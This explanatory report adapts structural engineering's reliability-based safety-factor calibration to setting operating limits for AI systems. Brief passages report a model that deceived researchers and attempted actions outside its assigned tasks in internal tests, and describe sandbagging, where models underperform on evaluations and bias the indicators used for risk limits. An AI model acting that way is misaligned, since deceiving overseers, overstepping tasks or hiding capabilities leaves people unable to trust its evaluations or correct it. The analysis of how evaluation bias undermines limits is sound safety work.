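# Calibrating conservative operating limits for AI systems from noisy risk indicators

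## What would a calibrated operating limit for an AI system do?

An operating limit for an AI system restricts how people may use the system or how far its developer may release it. It can specify who gets access, at what scale, with how much autonomy, or up to what measured capability. Developers and regulators set such limits using capability tests, findings from "red teams" (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and incident reports, all of which are uncertain evidence of the harm a system could do. Structural engineers face a similar problem, because they must choose the size of a beam before anyone knows exactly how strong the steel will be or how much the floor will have to carry. Modern building codes handle this by calibration, which means choosing safety factors so that the resulting risk matches a stated target.

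### From a factor of safety to a stated probability

A steel beam under a floor fails when the load on it exceeds its strength, which engineers also call its resistance. The traditional safeguard is a factor of safety, the ratio of the beam's strength to the load the designer expects. A beam that can carry 150 kilonewtons and is expected to carry 100 has a factor of safety of 1.5.

But both of those figures are averages. Some batches of steel are weaker than others, and a floor meant for desks may end up holding a crowd. Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 introduction to the newer method for steel designers, starts from the premise that even the most carefully designed structure has a small chance that the load will exceed its strength.

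The chance of failure depends on the scatter in strength and load, which the factor of safety leaves out. Suppose the strength averages 150 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9, and the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 12. If the two are independent and follow the normal bell curve, the gap between strength and load averages 50, with a standard deviation of √(9² + 12²) = 15. The beam fails if the gap drops below zero, which is 50/15 = 3.3 standard deviations below its average. Engineers call this number the reliability index, β. The beam therefore fails in about one in 2,300 cases.

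If both standard deviations double, the averages and the factor of safety of 1.5 stay the same, but the beam fails about once in 21 cases. Strengthening it to a factor of 1.7 reduces this to about once in 100. The strengthened beam is still more than twenty times as likely to fail as the first one, despite its higher factor of safety.

In geotechnical engineering, structures with the same factor of safety can have very different probabilities of failure. *Risk Assessment and Management for Geotechnical Design of Offshore Installations* (Lacasse, Nadim and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a chart that three practitioners compiled from over 75 projects, mostly dams, slopes and retaining structures. On the chart, a factor of safety of 1.5 can go with an annual failure probability anywhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100, depending on how well the engineers investigated, built and monitored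 the structure. The probabilities rest partly on expert judgement, and Lacasse and colleagues warn against using the chart to convert factors into probabilities, but the judgement would have to be very poor to produce a spread of five orders of magnitude by itself.

*Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history published by NIST, the US national standards institute, describes how engineers set safety factors for most of the twentieth century. It was written by Bruce Ellingwood, who led the reform of the American load rules. A code might require that the computed stress stay below 60% of the stress at which the steel yields, which implies a safety factor of 5/3. The number came from experience, and nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. A 2008 article in the bridge magazine *Aspire* describes the same practice for highway bridges. Code writers chose the factors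 subjectively, and although the bridges proved safe, no one could say how safe they were.

Ellingwood thinks engineers' judgement works well as long as a technology is stable or changes slowly, because they then have time to learn from failures. But several disasters around 1970, including the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, exposed weaknesses in the building codes. In 1979 Ellingwood, Galambos and two colleagues developed a common set of load rules for all building materials, which became part of the American standard in 1982.

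The code writers reverse the old order by first choosing a target probability of failure and then finding the factors that achieve it. If the target for the beams above is 1 in 2,300, the first beam needs an average strength of 150, and the second needs 200 because its scatter is larger. The factors are then 1.5 and 2.0, and both give the same probability of failure. (Actual codes split the margin into partial factors, one for each source of uncertainty.) A design that fails more often than the target is unacceptable, and one that fails much less often is, in the words of the NIST history, "needlessly expensive."

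### What the person releasing a model knows

The developer of a new AI model faces a similar decision. In late September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had fallen short on safety. According to press accounts summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and attempted actions outside its assigned tasks. The main improvement people expected from it was in handling tasks without human help, so the test results bore on the ability that would have made it useful.

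A phrase like "the bar" separates acceptable from unacceptable but, like the factor of 5/3, doesn't specify the chance of harm on either side.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes several limits short of withholding a model altogether. A developer can release the model to a small group first, or vet its users. It can also run the model as an online service, so that it can step in when someone misuses the model. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gives up that control, since no one can recall them afterwards.

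To choose among these steps, the developer has to rely on risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that people take as signs of risk. A school that wants to keep contagious children at home cannot measure contagion at the gate, so it measures temperature. Its operating limit is the rule that a child with a temperature above 38 °C goes home. For AI, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a model's performance on specific tasks as an example of a risk indicator. The share of red-team attacks that succeed and the number of incidents are also risk indicators.

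An indicator can mislead in at least three ways, and the remedies differ.

Noise is random error that changes from one measurement to the next. A thermometer may read 37.9, then 38.2, then 38.0 on the same child within a minute. Averaging more measurements reduces the effect of noise. If a red team gets past a model's safeguards in 8 of 400 independent attempts, the estimated success rate is 2%, with a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400), or 0.7 percentage points. Four times as many attempts would cut that error in half.

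Bias is error that pushes every measurement in the same direction. A thermometer that reads half a degree low will still do so on the hundredth try. In the red-team example, if all the testers overlook the same method of attack, 1,600 attempts will give a very precise figure that is too low. The model can also cause bias. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern researchers call sandbagging.

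Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions the data came from and the conditions in which the system is used. Suppose the school worked out its 38 °C rule on children sitting quietly in class, then applied it to children who had just run from the bus. The thermometer would still be accurate, but the rule would no longer sort the children properly. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice. The models still scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did, so someone who looked only at the benchmarks would not have expected the increase.

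### Capability, risk and permission

Discussions of AI safety use the word "threshold" for several different things, which causes much confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates two of them.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safety measures. One example is the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software without human help. Testers can check more or less directly whether a model has this ability.

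A risk threshold specifies how likely a harm of a given severity may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For AI, Campos and colleagues, who use the term "risk tolerance", give an illustrative limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Testing the model alone cannot measure this risk because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, it also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how capable they are, and how well society has prepared.

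The third idea, an operating limit, defines what an AI system is permitted to do. A company may tie this permission to a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, rules out deploying models with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But the permission is still separate from the capability, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters.

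Suppose a model would give a determined attacker a 1% chance per year of carrying out a seriously damaging cyberattack, and that one user in a million would try. With 100 million users, there are about 100 attackers, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With the same model and 10 million users, there are about 10 attackers, and the chance is roughly 10%. If society has set the risk threshold at 10% per year, the operating limit is about 10 million users.

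A calibrated operating limit turns a tolerable level of risk and the test results into a rule about use. It also needs a safety margin. If the testers missed something and an attacker's true chance of success is 5%, then 10 million users carry a risk of about 40%, four times the threshold. A limit of 2 million users would have kept the risk within the threshold despite the mistake. Whether the developer should have allowed for an error of that size depends on the quality of the tests, which the calculation doesn't measure.

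In practice, few people attempt the full chain. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. These thresholds capture whether a harm is possible but often neglect outside conditions that affect how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues think this is partly unavoidable for now because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. That seems a sensible compromise, though companies would still have to make the hard risk estimate earlier, when setting the capability thresholds.

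### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever sets an operating limit for an AI system can make two kinds of error: releasing a dangerous system or restricting a safe one. A conservative limit makes the first error less likely but the second more likely, and restricting a safe system deprives people of its help in medicine, research or education. Karl Terzaghi, a founder of soil mechanics, described a similar problem in engineering in 1961, in a passage that Lacasse and colleagues quote. He said engineers had dealt with uncertainty either by adopting an excessive factor of safety, which he called wasteful, or by assuming that conditions would match average experience, which he called dangerous. Policymakers face a related choice, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Early action may lock in measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

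A numerical example shows the trade-off between the two errors. Suppose dangerous models average 70 points on a test of hazardous skills and harmless ones average 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The developer restricts any model that scores above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Standard deviation | Dangerous models released | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 16% | 16% |
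| 50 | 10 | 2% | 50% |
| 60 | 5 | 2% | 2% |

The conservative choice of moving the cut-off from 60 to 50 prevents most of the dangerous releases, but it also blocks half of the harmless models. Halving the scatter in the test results gives the same protection while blocking almost no harmless models, so improving the test can help more than tightening the cut-off.

Bias undoes this. If dangerous models underperform on the test by 10 points, their average falls to 60, and half of them score below the cut-off of 60 and are released, even with the smaller scatter. More runs of the same test would not reveal the problem.

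The structural method looks attractive for AI because the technology changes too fast for developers to find factors of safety by slow trial and error, as engineers once did. But that speed also leaves little time to collect the data the calculation needs. Bengio and colleagues note that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet quantifiable reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Engineers calibrated their codes with measured loads and tested steel. Can their method still produce a trustworthy limit when the indicators are noisy and possibly biased by an unknown amount, and the conditions of use differ from those of the tests?

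## How do structural codes derive safety factors from data?

Structural engineers calculate safety factors from the average and scatter of both strength and load, plus a target reliability. Designers can then apply these factors as multipliers without doing any probability theory.

### From a target to a required strength

Engineers write the gap between strength and load as g = R − S, where R is the resistance and S the load. The limit state is the boundary between survival and failure, where g = 0.

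With μ for an average and σ for a standard deviation, the reliability index from the previous section is

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

If R and S are independent and normally distributed, the failure probability is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

A code writer sets a target for β and solves the formula for the average strength that meets it. Suppose a beam must carry a load that averages 100 kilonewtons (kN). The load has a coefficient of variation (V), which is the standard deviation divided by the average, of 20%, and the strength of such beams has a V of 10%. The target is β = 3.8, which European codes use for ordinary buildings over 50 years (the next section covers how code writers choose it).

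Call the ratio of average strength to average load k. The formula becomes

3.8 = (k − 1) / √((0.10k)² + 0.20²)

Squaring both sides gives 0.8556k² − 2k + 0.4224 = 0, whose larger root is k = 2.10. The average beam must therefore carry 210 kN, and about 1 beam in 14,000 will fail.

If the load scatters by 40%, the required ratio rises to 2.87. Keeping the old ratio of 2.10 would give a β of 2.4 and a failure probability of about 1 in 140.

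### The likeliest way to fail

The ratio of 2.10 is right only for this combination of scatter in strength and scatter in load. To write a rule that covers other beams, code writers need to know how much of the margin accounts for each.

The 210 kN beam could fail under many combinations of load and strength. If the load is at its average of 100 kN, failure requires a strength 5.2 standard deviations below average. If the strength is at its average of 210 kN, failure requires a load 5.5 standard deviations above average. Failure is much more likely to come from a below-average strength combined with an above-average load. In the most likely combination, both are 152 kN, which puts the strength 2.75 standard deviations below its average and the load 2.62 above.

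Engineers call this combination the design point. Because strength and load are independent, the two distances combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, giving √(2.75² + 2.62²) = 3.8. This result is the reliability index, the shortest distance from the average state to failure, measured in standard deviations.

Dividing each side of the triangle by β gives the sensitivity factors, α, which are 0.725 for the strength and −0.689 for the load. The load's factor is negative because the load has to rise for the beam to fail. The squares of the factors add up to 1, and each square is that variable's share of the total variance, which is 53% for the strength and 47% for the load.

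The value of each variable at the design point, its design value, is

x* = μ(1 − αβV)

The design strength is 210 × (1 − 0.725 × 3.8 × 0.10), or 152 kN. The design load is 100 × (1 + 0.689 × 3.8 × 0.20), which is also 152 kN. A designer can now replace the whole probability calculation with a check that the design strength is at least as large as the design load.

Köhler (2020) points out in the lecture notes *Calibration* that each α depends on the standard deviations of both strength and load, so the formula doesn't separate the two as it seems to. Finding the α values therefore requires solving the full problem first.

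The European codes avoid this by fixing α at 0.8 for the main strength variable and −0.7 for the main load. The squares of these values add up to 1.13 rather than 1, so the rule gives slightly more safety than the target. In the example, the design strength becomes 0.696 times the average strength and the design load becomes 153 kN, so the average beam must carry 220 kN. The ratio is now 2.20 and the actual β is 4.04.

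The beam is about 5% stronger than it needs to be, but the same pair of numbers works for many different structures. For two normal variables, the rule meets the target whenever the load's standard deviation is between roughly 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the strength. Well outside that range, it falls short. If nearly all the scatter came from the load, β would fall towards 0.7 × 3.8, or 2.7. Köhler gives an α of 1 for a variable that dominates in this way.

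### From design values to partial factors

Designers generally look up characteristic values, which are already cautious, rather than averages. The characteristic strength is usually the level that 95% of specimens exceed, and the characteristic value of a variable load is usually the level with a 2% chance of being exceeded in a year. A partial safety factor, γ, converts the characteristic value into a more cautious design value. For strength, γ is the characteristic value divided by the design value, and for load it is the design value divided by the characteristic value.

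Applying the same 95% and 2% levels to the 210 kN beam gives a characteristic strength of 175.7 kN and a characteristic load of 141.1 kN. Both have a design value of 152.4 kN. The strength factor is therefore 175.7/152.4 = 1.15, and the load factor is 152.4/141.1 = 1.08.

A safety factor means little without the value it multiplies and the other factors in the same rule. For example, a load factor of 1.08 is applied to a characteristic load that is already 41% above the average. Köhler calculates two sets of factors for one beam, covering its strength, its own weight and a variable load. The first set is 1.05, 1.34 and 1.44, the second is 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31, and both lead to the same beam with the same reliability.

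### Variables that do not follow the bell curve

A normal curve has no lower limit, so it gives every beam some chance of having negative strength. This hardly matters when the scatter is 10%. But if the strength in the example scattered by 20%, as the load does, the normal formula would require the average strength to be 4.5 times the average load. If both variables instead follow lognormal curves, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed and they never drop below zero, the required ratio is only 2.9. The scatters and target are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curves.

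Engineers often use a lognormal curve for strength, a normal curve for a structure's own weight, and a Gumbel curve, which describes the largest value in a period, for loads such as wind. With an α of 0.8 and a β of 3.8, the design strength is the level that about 1 specimen in 850 fails to reach, whatever the curve. The load exceeds its design value about 1 time in 260.

To find the actual α values for such variables, engineers use the first-order reliability method. Ellingwood, Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell, the four engineers behind the American load rules, set it out in 1980 in the National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577*. The calculation runs in a loop:

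1. Guess a value of β and a design point. The averages will do as a start.
2. Replace each variable that is not normal with a bell curve that has the same cumulative probability and the same density at the design point.
3. Work out each α from the variable's standard deviation and from how steeply g changes with that variable at the design point.
4. Move the design point to match the new α values, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.
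5. Find the β that puts the design point exactly on the limit state, and repeat until β settles too.

The method is "first-order" because it treats the boundary between survival and failure as flat near the design point.

The study works through the example of a steel beam whose average bending strength is 1.8 times the load. The strength is the product of the steel's yield stress, which scatters by 10%, and a measure of the beam's cross-section, which scatters by 5%. β starts at a guess of 3.0, rises to 5.00, and converges at 5.14. At the design point, the yield stress is 36% below its average and the cross-section measure is 13% below its average.

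An older method linearized the failure boundary at the variables' mean values, far from where failure happens. For the same beam, it gave a β of 3.97 when the engineer wrote the limit state in terms of strength and 4.28 when they wrote it in terms of stress. Those values imply failure probabilities that differ by a factor of almost four. Linearizing at the design point instead removes this inconsistency.

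### One set of factors for many structures

The factors derived so far fit a single beam. A code has to cover thousands of different structures with a short list of factors, and no short list can match the target reliability for all of them.

Köhler shows the problem with a beam that carries its own weight and a variable load at the middle. In a longer beam, more of the bending comes from the weight, which scatters by 15%, and less from the variable load, which scatters by 40%. Köhler tuned three partial factors to a range of spans, then did the same with one overall safety factor. The squared deviations from the target β added up to 1.88 with the single factor and 0.026 with the three. Changing a single factor raises or lowers the reliability of all the spans together, while changing three can also reduce the differences between them.

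For a whole code, Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, describes a procedure that starts by defining which structures the code covers, what the target is, and how many factors designers will have to handle. The code writers then pick a set of typical designs, with a probability model for each load and strength. They size every design using trial factors, compute its β, and adjust the factors to make this sum as small as possible:

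W = Σ wⱼ(βⱼ − β_target)²

Here βⱼ is the reliability index of design j, and wⱼ is a weight for how common that design is. Finally, the code writers adjust the result using engineering judgement and tradition.

Sørensen's example has 54 cases, which combine three materials, two kinds of variable load and nine mixtures of permanent and variable load.

| Variable | Scatter (V) | Factor for β = 3.8 | Factor for β = 4.8 |
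|---|---|---|---|
| Steel strength | 5% | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Concrete strength | 15% | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Timber strength | 20% | 1.27 | 1.45 |
| Imposed load | 20% | 1.24 | 1.53 |
| Environmental load | 40% | 1.39 | 1.83 |

Raising the target reliability increases the safety factor most for the quantities with the most scatter. The factor for steel rises by about 5%, and the factor for environmental loads by about 32%.

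The sum W penalizes a design as much for exceeding the target β as for falling short of it by the same amount, which is odd if the aim is to control risk. Two designs with β values of 3.3 and 4.3 average 3.8, but the first fails about once in 2,000 cases and the second about once in 117,000. Together they fail 3.4 times as often as two designs that both have a β of 3.8. Code writers can avoid this by measuring the distance in failure probabilities, giving more weight to shortfalls, or setting a minimum β for every design. Sørensen mentions all three options, which seem better than the plain sum of squares for a limit meant to be conservative.

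### The American load factors of 1980

The 1980 study was the first to do this for all the common building materials at once. According to the NIST history, the profession worried that the groups writing rules for steel, concrete and timber would each develop their own loads. Most buildings mix materials, so designers would have faced incompatible rules.

The four engineers first collected data. A building's own weight, or dead load, averaged 5% more than designers calculate, with a scatter of 10%. The scatter was 25% for the largest load from people and furniture over 50 years (the live load), 37% for wind, and over 100% for earthquakes.

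The estimate of a steel beam's strength had three parts. Beams in tests were on average 2% stronger than the design formula predicted, with a scatter of 6%. The steel was on average 5% stronger than specified, with a scatter of 10%, and the dimensions had a scatter of 5%. Combining the three scatters gives √(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or 13%.

Some of the inputs were judgments. Where data were scarce, the engineers could calculate a standard deviation from the range in which they expected about 95% of values to fall. They also increased the estimated variation to account for their uncertainty about the true average. The total coefficient of variation is √(V² + V_B²), where V is the coefficient of variation of the data and V_B, which someone still has to estimate, is that of the error in the estimated average.

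They then calculated β for members designed under the codes of the time.

| Member | β |
|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | 7.4 |
| Brick wall, not inspected | 4.7 |
| Concrete beam, bending | 2.8 |
| Steel beam, bending | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement, shear | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, earthquake in Los Angeles | 1.5 |

The first row corresponds to a failure probability of 1 in 15 trillion over 50 years, and the last row to 1 in 15. The engineers call such probabilities "notional", meaning that they are useful for comparing designs but don't predict how often buildings will collapse, which also depends on things the calculation leaves out, such as human error. The spread still shows how unevenly the old rules had distributed safety.

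The study used target β values typical of designs that the profession already considered satisfactory: 3.0 for dead load combined with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind is included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. The engineers then looked for the factors that came closest to these targets, using a variant of the squared distance that compares required strengths instead of β values. Without extensive data, they weighted each design by their best estimate of how common it was, but the results depended much more on the range of designs they included than on the weights.

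American codes multiply the strength by a resistance factor below 1, written φ, while European codes divide it by a factor above 1. If each material had been given its own load factors, the best live-load factor would have been 2.10 for steel beams and 1.83 for a common type of concrete beam. The engineers wanted one value for all materials, so they chose 1.6 and adjusted each material's φ to compensate.

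The calculation also favoured a dead-load factor of about 1.1, but the engineers set it at 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept such a low value. So although the calibration was meant to replace subjective factors, some of its final numbers still came from judgement about what people would tolerate.

The main rule became

φ × strength ≥ 1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load

with companion rules that use a factor of 1.3 for wind and 1.5 for earthquakes. Two floors show what changed. Each carries a total of 150 kN, and under the old steel rule, with its single factor of 5/3, both need a strength of 250 kN. Under the new rule, with a φ of 0.85, a floor with 50 kN of dead load and 100 kN of live load needs 259 kN. A floor with 100 kN of dead load and 50 kN of live load needs only 235 kN, because its load is easier to predict.

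The new factors narrowed the range of β for representative steel beams from 2.1–3.1 to 2.5–3.0. NIST reports that the load rules stayed essentially the same through the 1998 edition of the American standard.

### Recalibrating the Eurocodes

The European codes have a simpler set of load factors, 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for every variable load, whether from wind, snow or people. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested how well these factors work on 810 typical design cases. The cases covered nine combinations of material and type of failure, with concrete beams in bending given the largest weight, 40%. The probability models came from the background work described in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues).

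Under the simplest of the three permitted ways to combine loads, the average β was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Those extremes correspond to notional failure rates of one in 120 and one in almost 300,000. The researchers then let each kind of load have its own factor and chose the factors that minimised the weighted squared distance between β and the target.

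| Load | Present factor | Recalibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Imposed (people, furniture) | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.50 | 2.35 |

The standard deviation of β fell to 0.24. Most of what remained was variation between materials, whose strength factors the researchers had left alone.

*Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019), a study of steel structures, also concluded that imposed, wind and snow loads need different factors. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor for the weight of materials that vary little and a "slightly larger" one for wind and snow.

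Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, dispute the need to raise the factor from 1.5 to 2.35. They found that the official wind and snow maps of several European countries already overstate the loads. Once they counted this margin, the present factors met the target. Ignoring it makes higher factors seem necessary, and using those factors wastes material.

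This objection looks especially serious for the snow factor. Köhler and colleagues set the characteristic snow load at exactly the 98% point of its distribution, so their calculation leaves out any extra caution in the national maps. They call their results preliminary and note that no one has reported higher failure rates in about 20 years of using the codes. They are more confident that reliability varies widely between designs, because that finding depends less on the choice of probability models.

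The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, also found that β varied widely under the factors individual countries had chosen. At a typical mix of loads, it ranged from 2.9 for a composite floor slab in Latvia to 6.8 for a masonry wall in the United Kingdom.

The dispute over snow shows how a correct optimisation can still give the wrong factor. If one part of the system contains a margin that the analysts don't know about, they will add a second one. An unknown optimistic bias would instead make the margin too small, and the calculation would look just as precise. The factor could also be wrong, with no sign of it in the calculation, if future loads don't scatter as past ones did, which a later section discusses.

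### Less scatter, smaller factor

Because the factors come from measured scatter, a builder who reduces the scatter can justify a smaller safety margin. In the 1980 study, prestressed concrete beams made in a plant had a strength scatter of 8.3% and needed a resistance factor φ between 0.83 and 0.90 to reach a β of 3.0. Similar beams cast on site had a scatter of 11% and needed a φ between 0.78 and 0.83. Designers can therefore count on more of the nominal strength of the plant-made beam, which is also slightly stronger on average.

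The new European concrete code lets designers make this kind of adjustment themselves. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors*, explain the formula in its Annex A:

γ = exp(αβV) / bias

The bias is the average real strength divided by the value that designers use in their calculations. For example, a column might punch through a concrete slab that has no shear reinforcement. The slab's resistance to punching varies with the cube root of the concrete's strength, so scatter in the concrete's strength causes only about a third as much scatter in the resistance. The slab's depth scatters by 5%, and the design formula has an error of 10.7%. Combining these with some smaller items gives a V of 13.7%. The bias is 1.085, so the factor is exp(0.8 × 3.8 × 0.137)/1.085, or 1.40, which is the value in the code.

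The largest uncertainty here is in the engineers' formula. Halving its error alone would lower the factor to 1.25, while building every slab to exactly the right depth would lower it only to 1.36.

*Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (Bakeer and Jäger, 2025) applies the same reasoning to inspections. It treats quality control as a filter that rejects poor batches, so the material that gets through varies less. With the usual European values of α and β, reducing the scatter in a structure's strength by one percentage point lowers the safety factor by about 1.4%.

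Researchers simulated two rounds of checks on a masonry wall, starting from assumed levels of scatter. The scatter fell from 25% to 18% for block strength, from 27% to 20% for mortar strength, and from 47% to 34% for alignment errors. The scatter in the whole wall's strength fell from 20% to 15%, which reduced the safety factor from 1.50 to 1.40.

Almost all of this gain came from the blocks and the alignment. The mortar varied more than the blocks did, but it affects the wall's strength much less. Mortar that is 10% weaker makes the wall only about 1.6% weaker, compared with about 6% for blocks. Even if inspectors removed all the variation in the mortar, the factor would fall only from 1.50 to about 1.49.

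## How is the target level of safety chosen?

Calibration turns a target level of safety into safety factors, but the target has to be chosen separately. Structural engineers have derived it from the safety of buildings that society already accepts, from comparing the cost of extra safety with the losses it prevents, and from limits on the risk to human life.

### Matching what people already accept

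The American code writers of 1980 took their targets from existing designs. Köhler (2020) points out in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* that the current Eurocode factors are also based mainly on long experience with building.

The argument for this approach is that existing codes are lenient enough for society to build what it needs, and people seem willing to live and work in the resulting structures. If the average level of safety is about right, code writers only have to reduce the variation around it. Errors in the probability models also matter less. If a model understates the strength of every beam by the same proportion, old and new designs both look weaker than they are, but they can still be compared. However, the method can't show whether the old level was too low or wastefully high.

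Countries with different building traditions ended up with different targets. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists values of β published around 1985, including 3.0 for the United States, 3.3 for Belgium, 3.6 for the Netherlands, 4.2 for Scandinavia and 4.7 for Germany. The targets differed less than these values suggest, because some are for a period of one year and others for 50 years.

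A β of 4.7 for one year means a failure probability of about 1.3 in a million. If each year is independent of the others, the probability of failure over 50 years is

1 − (1 − 0.0000013)⁵⁰ = 0.000065

which corresponds to a β of 3.8. The Eurocodes give both values for ordinary buildings, 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50, and under this assumption they are nearly the same requirement.

The German target of 4.7 was therefore equivalent to about 3.8 over 50 years, or 1 failure in 14,000. The American target of 3.0 already covered 50 years and allowed 1 failure in 740, about 19 times as many as the German target.

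The years are never fully independent, because a weak beam stays weak even though the wind changes every year. A beam that has survived its first years is probably not one of the weak ones, so each later year adds less risk. In the extreme case where nothing changes from year to year, a beam that survives the first year survives all 50, so a 50-year target of 3.8 requires a one-year β of only 3.8. Köhler considers the assumption of independence harmless as long as fixed quantities account for less than half of the total variance.

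### Comparing the cost of safety with the losses

A stronger building costs more but is less likely to fail. Vrouwenvelder gives a simple formula for the total expected cost:

C = C₀ + C₁X + n × C_f × P_f, with P_f = exp(−X/a)

Here X is the amount of strength the designer adds, C₁ is its price per unit, n is the number of years the building will stand, C_f is the cost of a failure and P_f is the annual failure probability. Each additional amount a of strength divides that probability by e, or about 2.7. The total cost is lowest when

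P_f = a × C₁ / (n × C_f)

The numerator is the cost of reducing the failure probability by a factor of 2.7, and the denominator is what failures would cost over the building's life if it failed once a year.

Suppose the collapse of an office building would cost $10 million for rebuilding and $30 million in other losses. If each $20,000 of extra steel divides the annual failure probability by 2.7, the annual probability that minimizes total expected cost over 50 years is 20,000 / (50 × 40 million), or 1 in 100,000. It would be 1 in 10,000 if the steel cost ten times as much, and 1 in a million if a collapse cost ten times as much.

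The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body that writes model rules for reliability calculations, used this kind of analysis on simple example structures. JCSS's *Target Reliability* recommends these values of β for one year:

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
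| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The values range from about 1 failure in 1,000 per year to about 1 in a million. The most common design situation is in the centre, with a β of 4.2, or about 1 failure in 100,000 per year.

The consequence class depends on a ratio, ρ, which is the cost of construction plus the losses from a failure, divided by the cost of construction. Typically, ρ is below 2 for farm buildings, between 2 and 5 for offices and apartments, and between 5 and 10 for major bridges and hospitals. The office building above has a ρ of 4. If ρ is above 10 and the losses are also large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which may show that the structure should not be built.

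Designers can also move between classes. A part that would break suddenly needs a higher β than one that sags first and gives people time to leave. JCSS recommends a lower class where loads or strengths scatter by more than 40%, as they often do in earthquakes, because high reliability would then be too expensive.

The Eurocode target of 4.7 is about ten times stricter than the JCSS value for the same ordinary buildings. Köhler could not find any documentation of how the Eurocode target was derived, and calculates that buildings designed with the Eurocode factors generally fall short of it. One annex of the code presents the values as minimums for every design, while another presents them as targets for the average design.

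The Eurocodes also set one-year β targets of 4.2 for structures whose failure would do little harm and 5.2 for those whose failure would do a great deal. Designers are supposed to reach these targets by multiplying the loads by 0.9 and 1.1 respectively. Köhler found that this changes β by less than the targets imply, and that β varies about as much among designs in the same class as the targets differ between the lowest and highest classes.

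Köhler would prefer to drop the fixed target and choose the safety factors that minimise the total expected cost of all the structures a code covers. That seems more consistent, but it requires code writers to estimate the cost of failure for every type of structure.

### Limits on the risk to life

The cheapest design may still put too many people in danger. One safeguard is to require any safety measure that saves lives at a price society is willing to pay. International standards estimate this price from an index of how much a country can afford to spend on reducing risk. The estimates Köhler reproduces, in dollars adjusted for purchasing power and at 3% interest, include $4.3 million per life saved in Australia, $2.8 million in the United States, $712,000 in Brazil and $48,000 in Mali. These figures come from what countries can spend on small changes in the chance of a death, and Köhler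 stresses that they don't measure the value of a person's life.

Suppose stronger columns would lower the annual chance of collapse by 1 in 100,000 in a building where a collapse would kill 50 people. At 3% interest and a 50-year life, the columns would be required under the American figure if they cost less than about $28,000. With the figure for Mali, the limit would be about $480.

Regulators can also limit the risk to each person. In Vrouwenvelder's version, the annual probability of failure multiplied by the chance that a failure kills a given person must stay below a multiple of 1 in 100,000. The multiple depends on how voluntary the risk is and how much it costs to reduce. For comparison, the annual risk of death is about 1 in 500 for rock climbers and 1 in 13,000 for people who travel by car.

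### Failures of different sizes

A target stated as β reflects how likely failure is, but not how severe. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, object that β treats slight local damage and complete collapse the same once load exceeds strength. They propose measuring the average shortfall, the amount by which load exceeds strength when the structure fails.

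In a simulation with a million runs for each of two structures, both failed in about 1% of runs, so both had a reliability index (β) of about 2.33. The average shortfall was 1.01 for one and 2.08 for the other, whose load occasionally took an extreme value.

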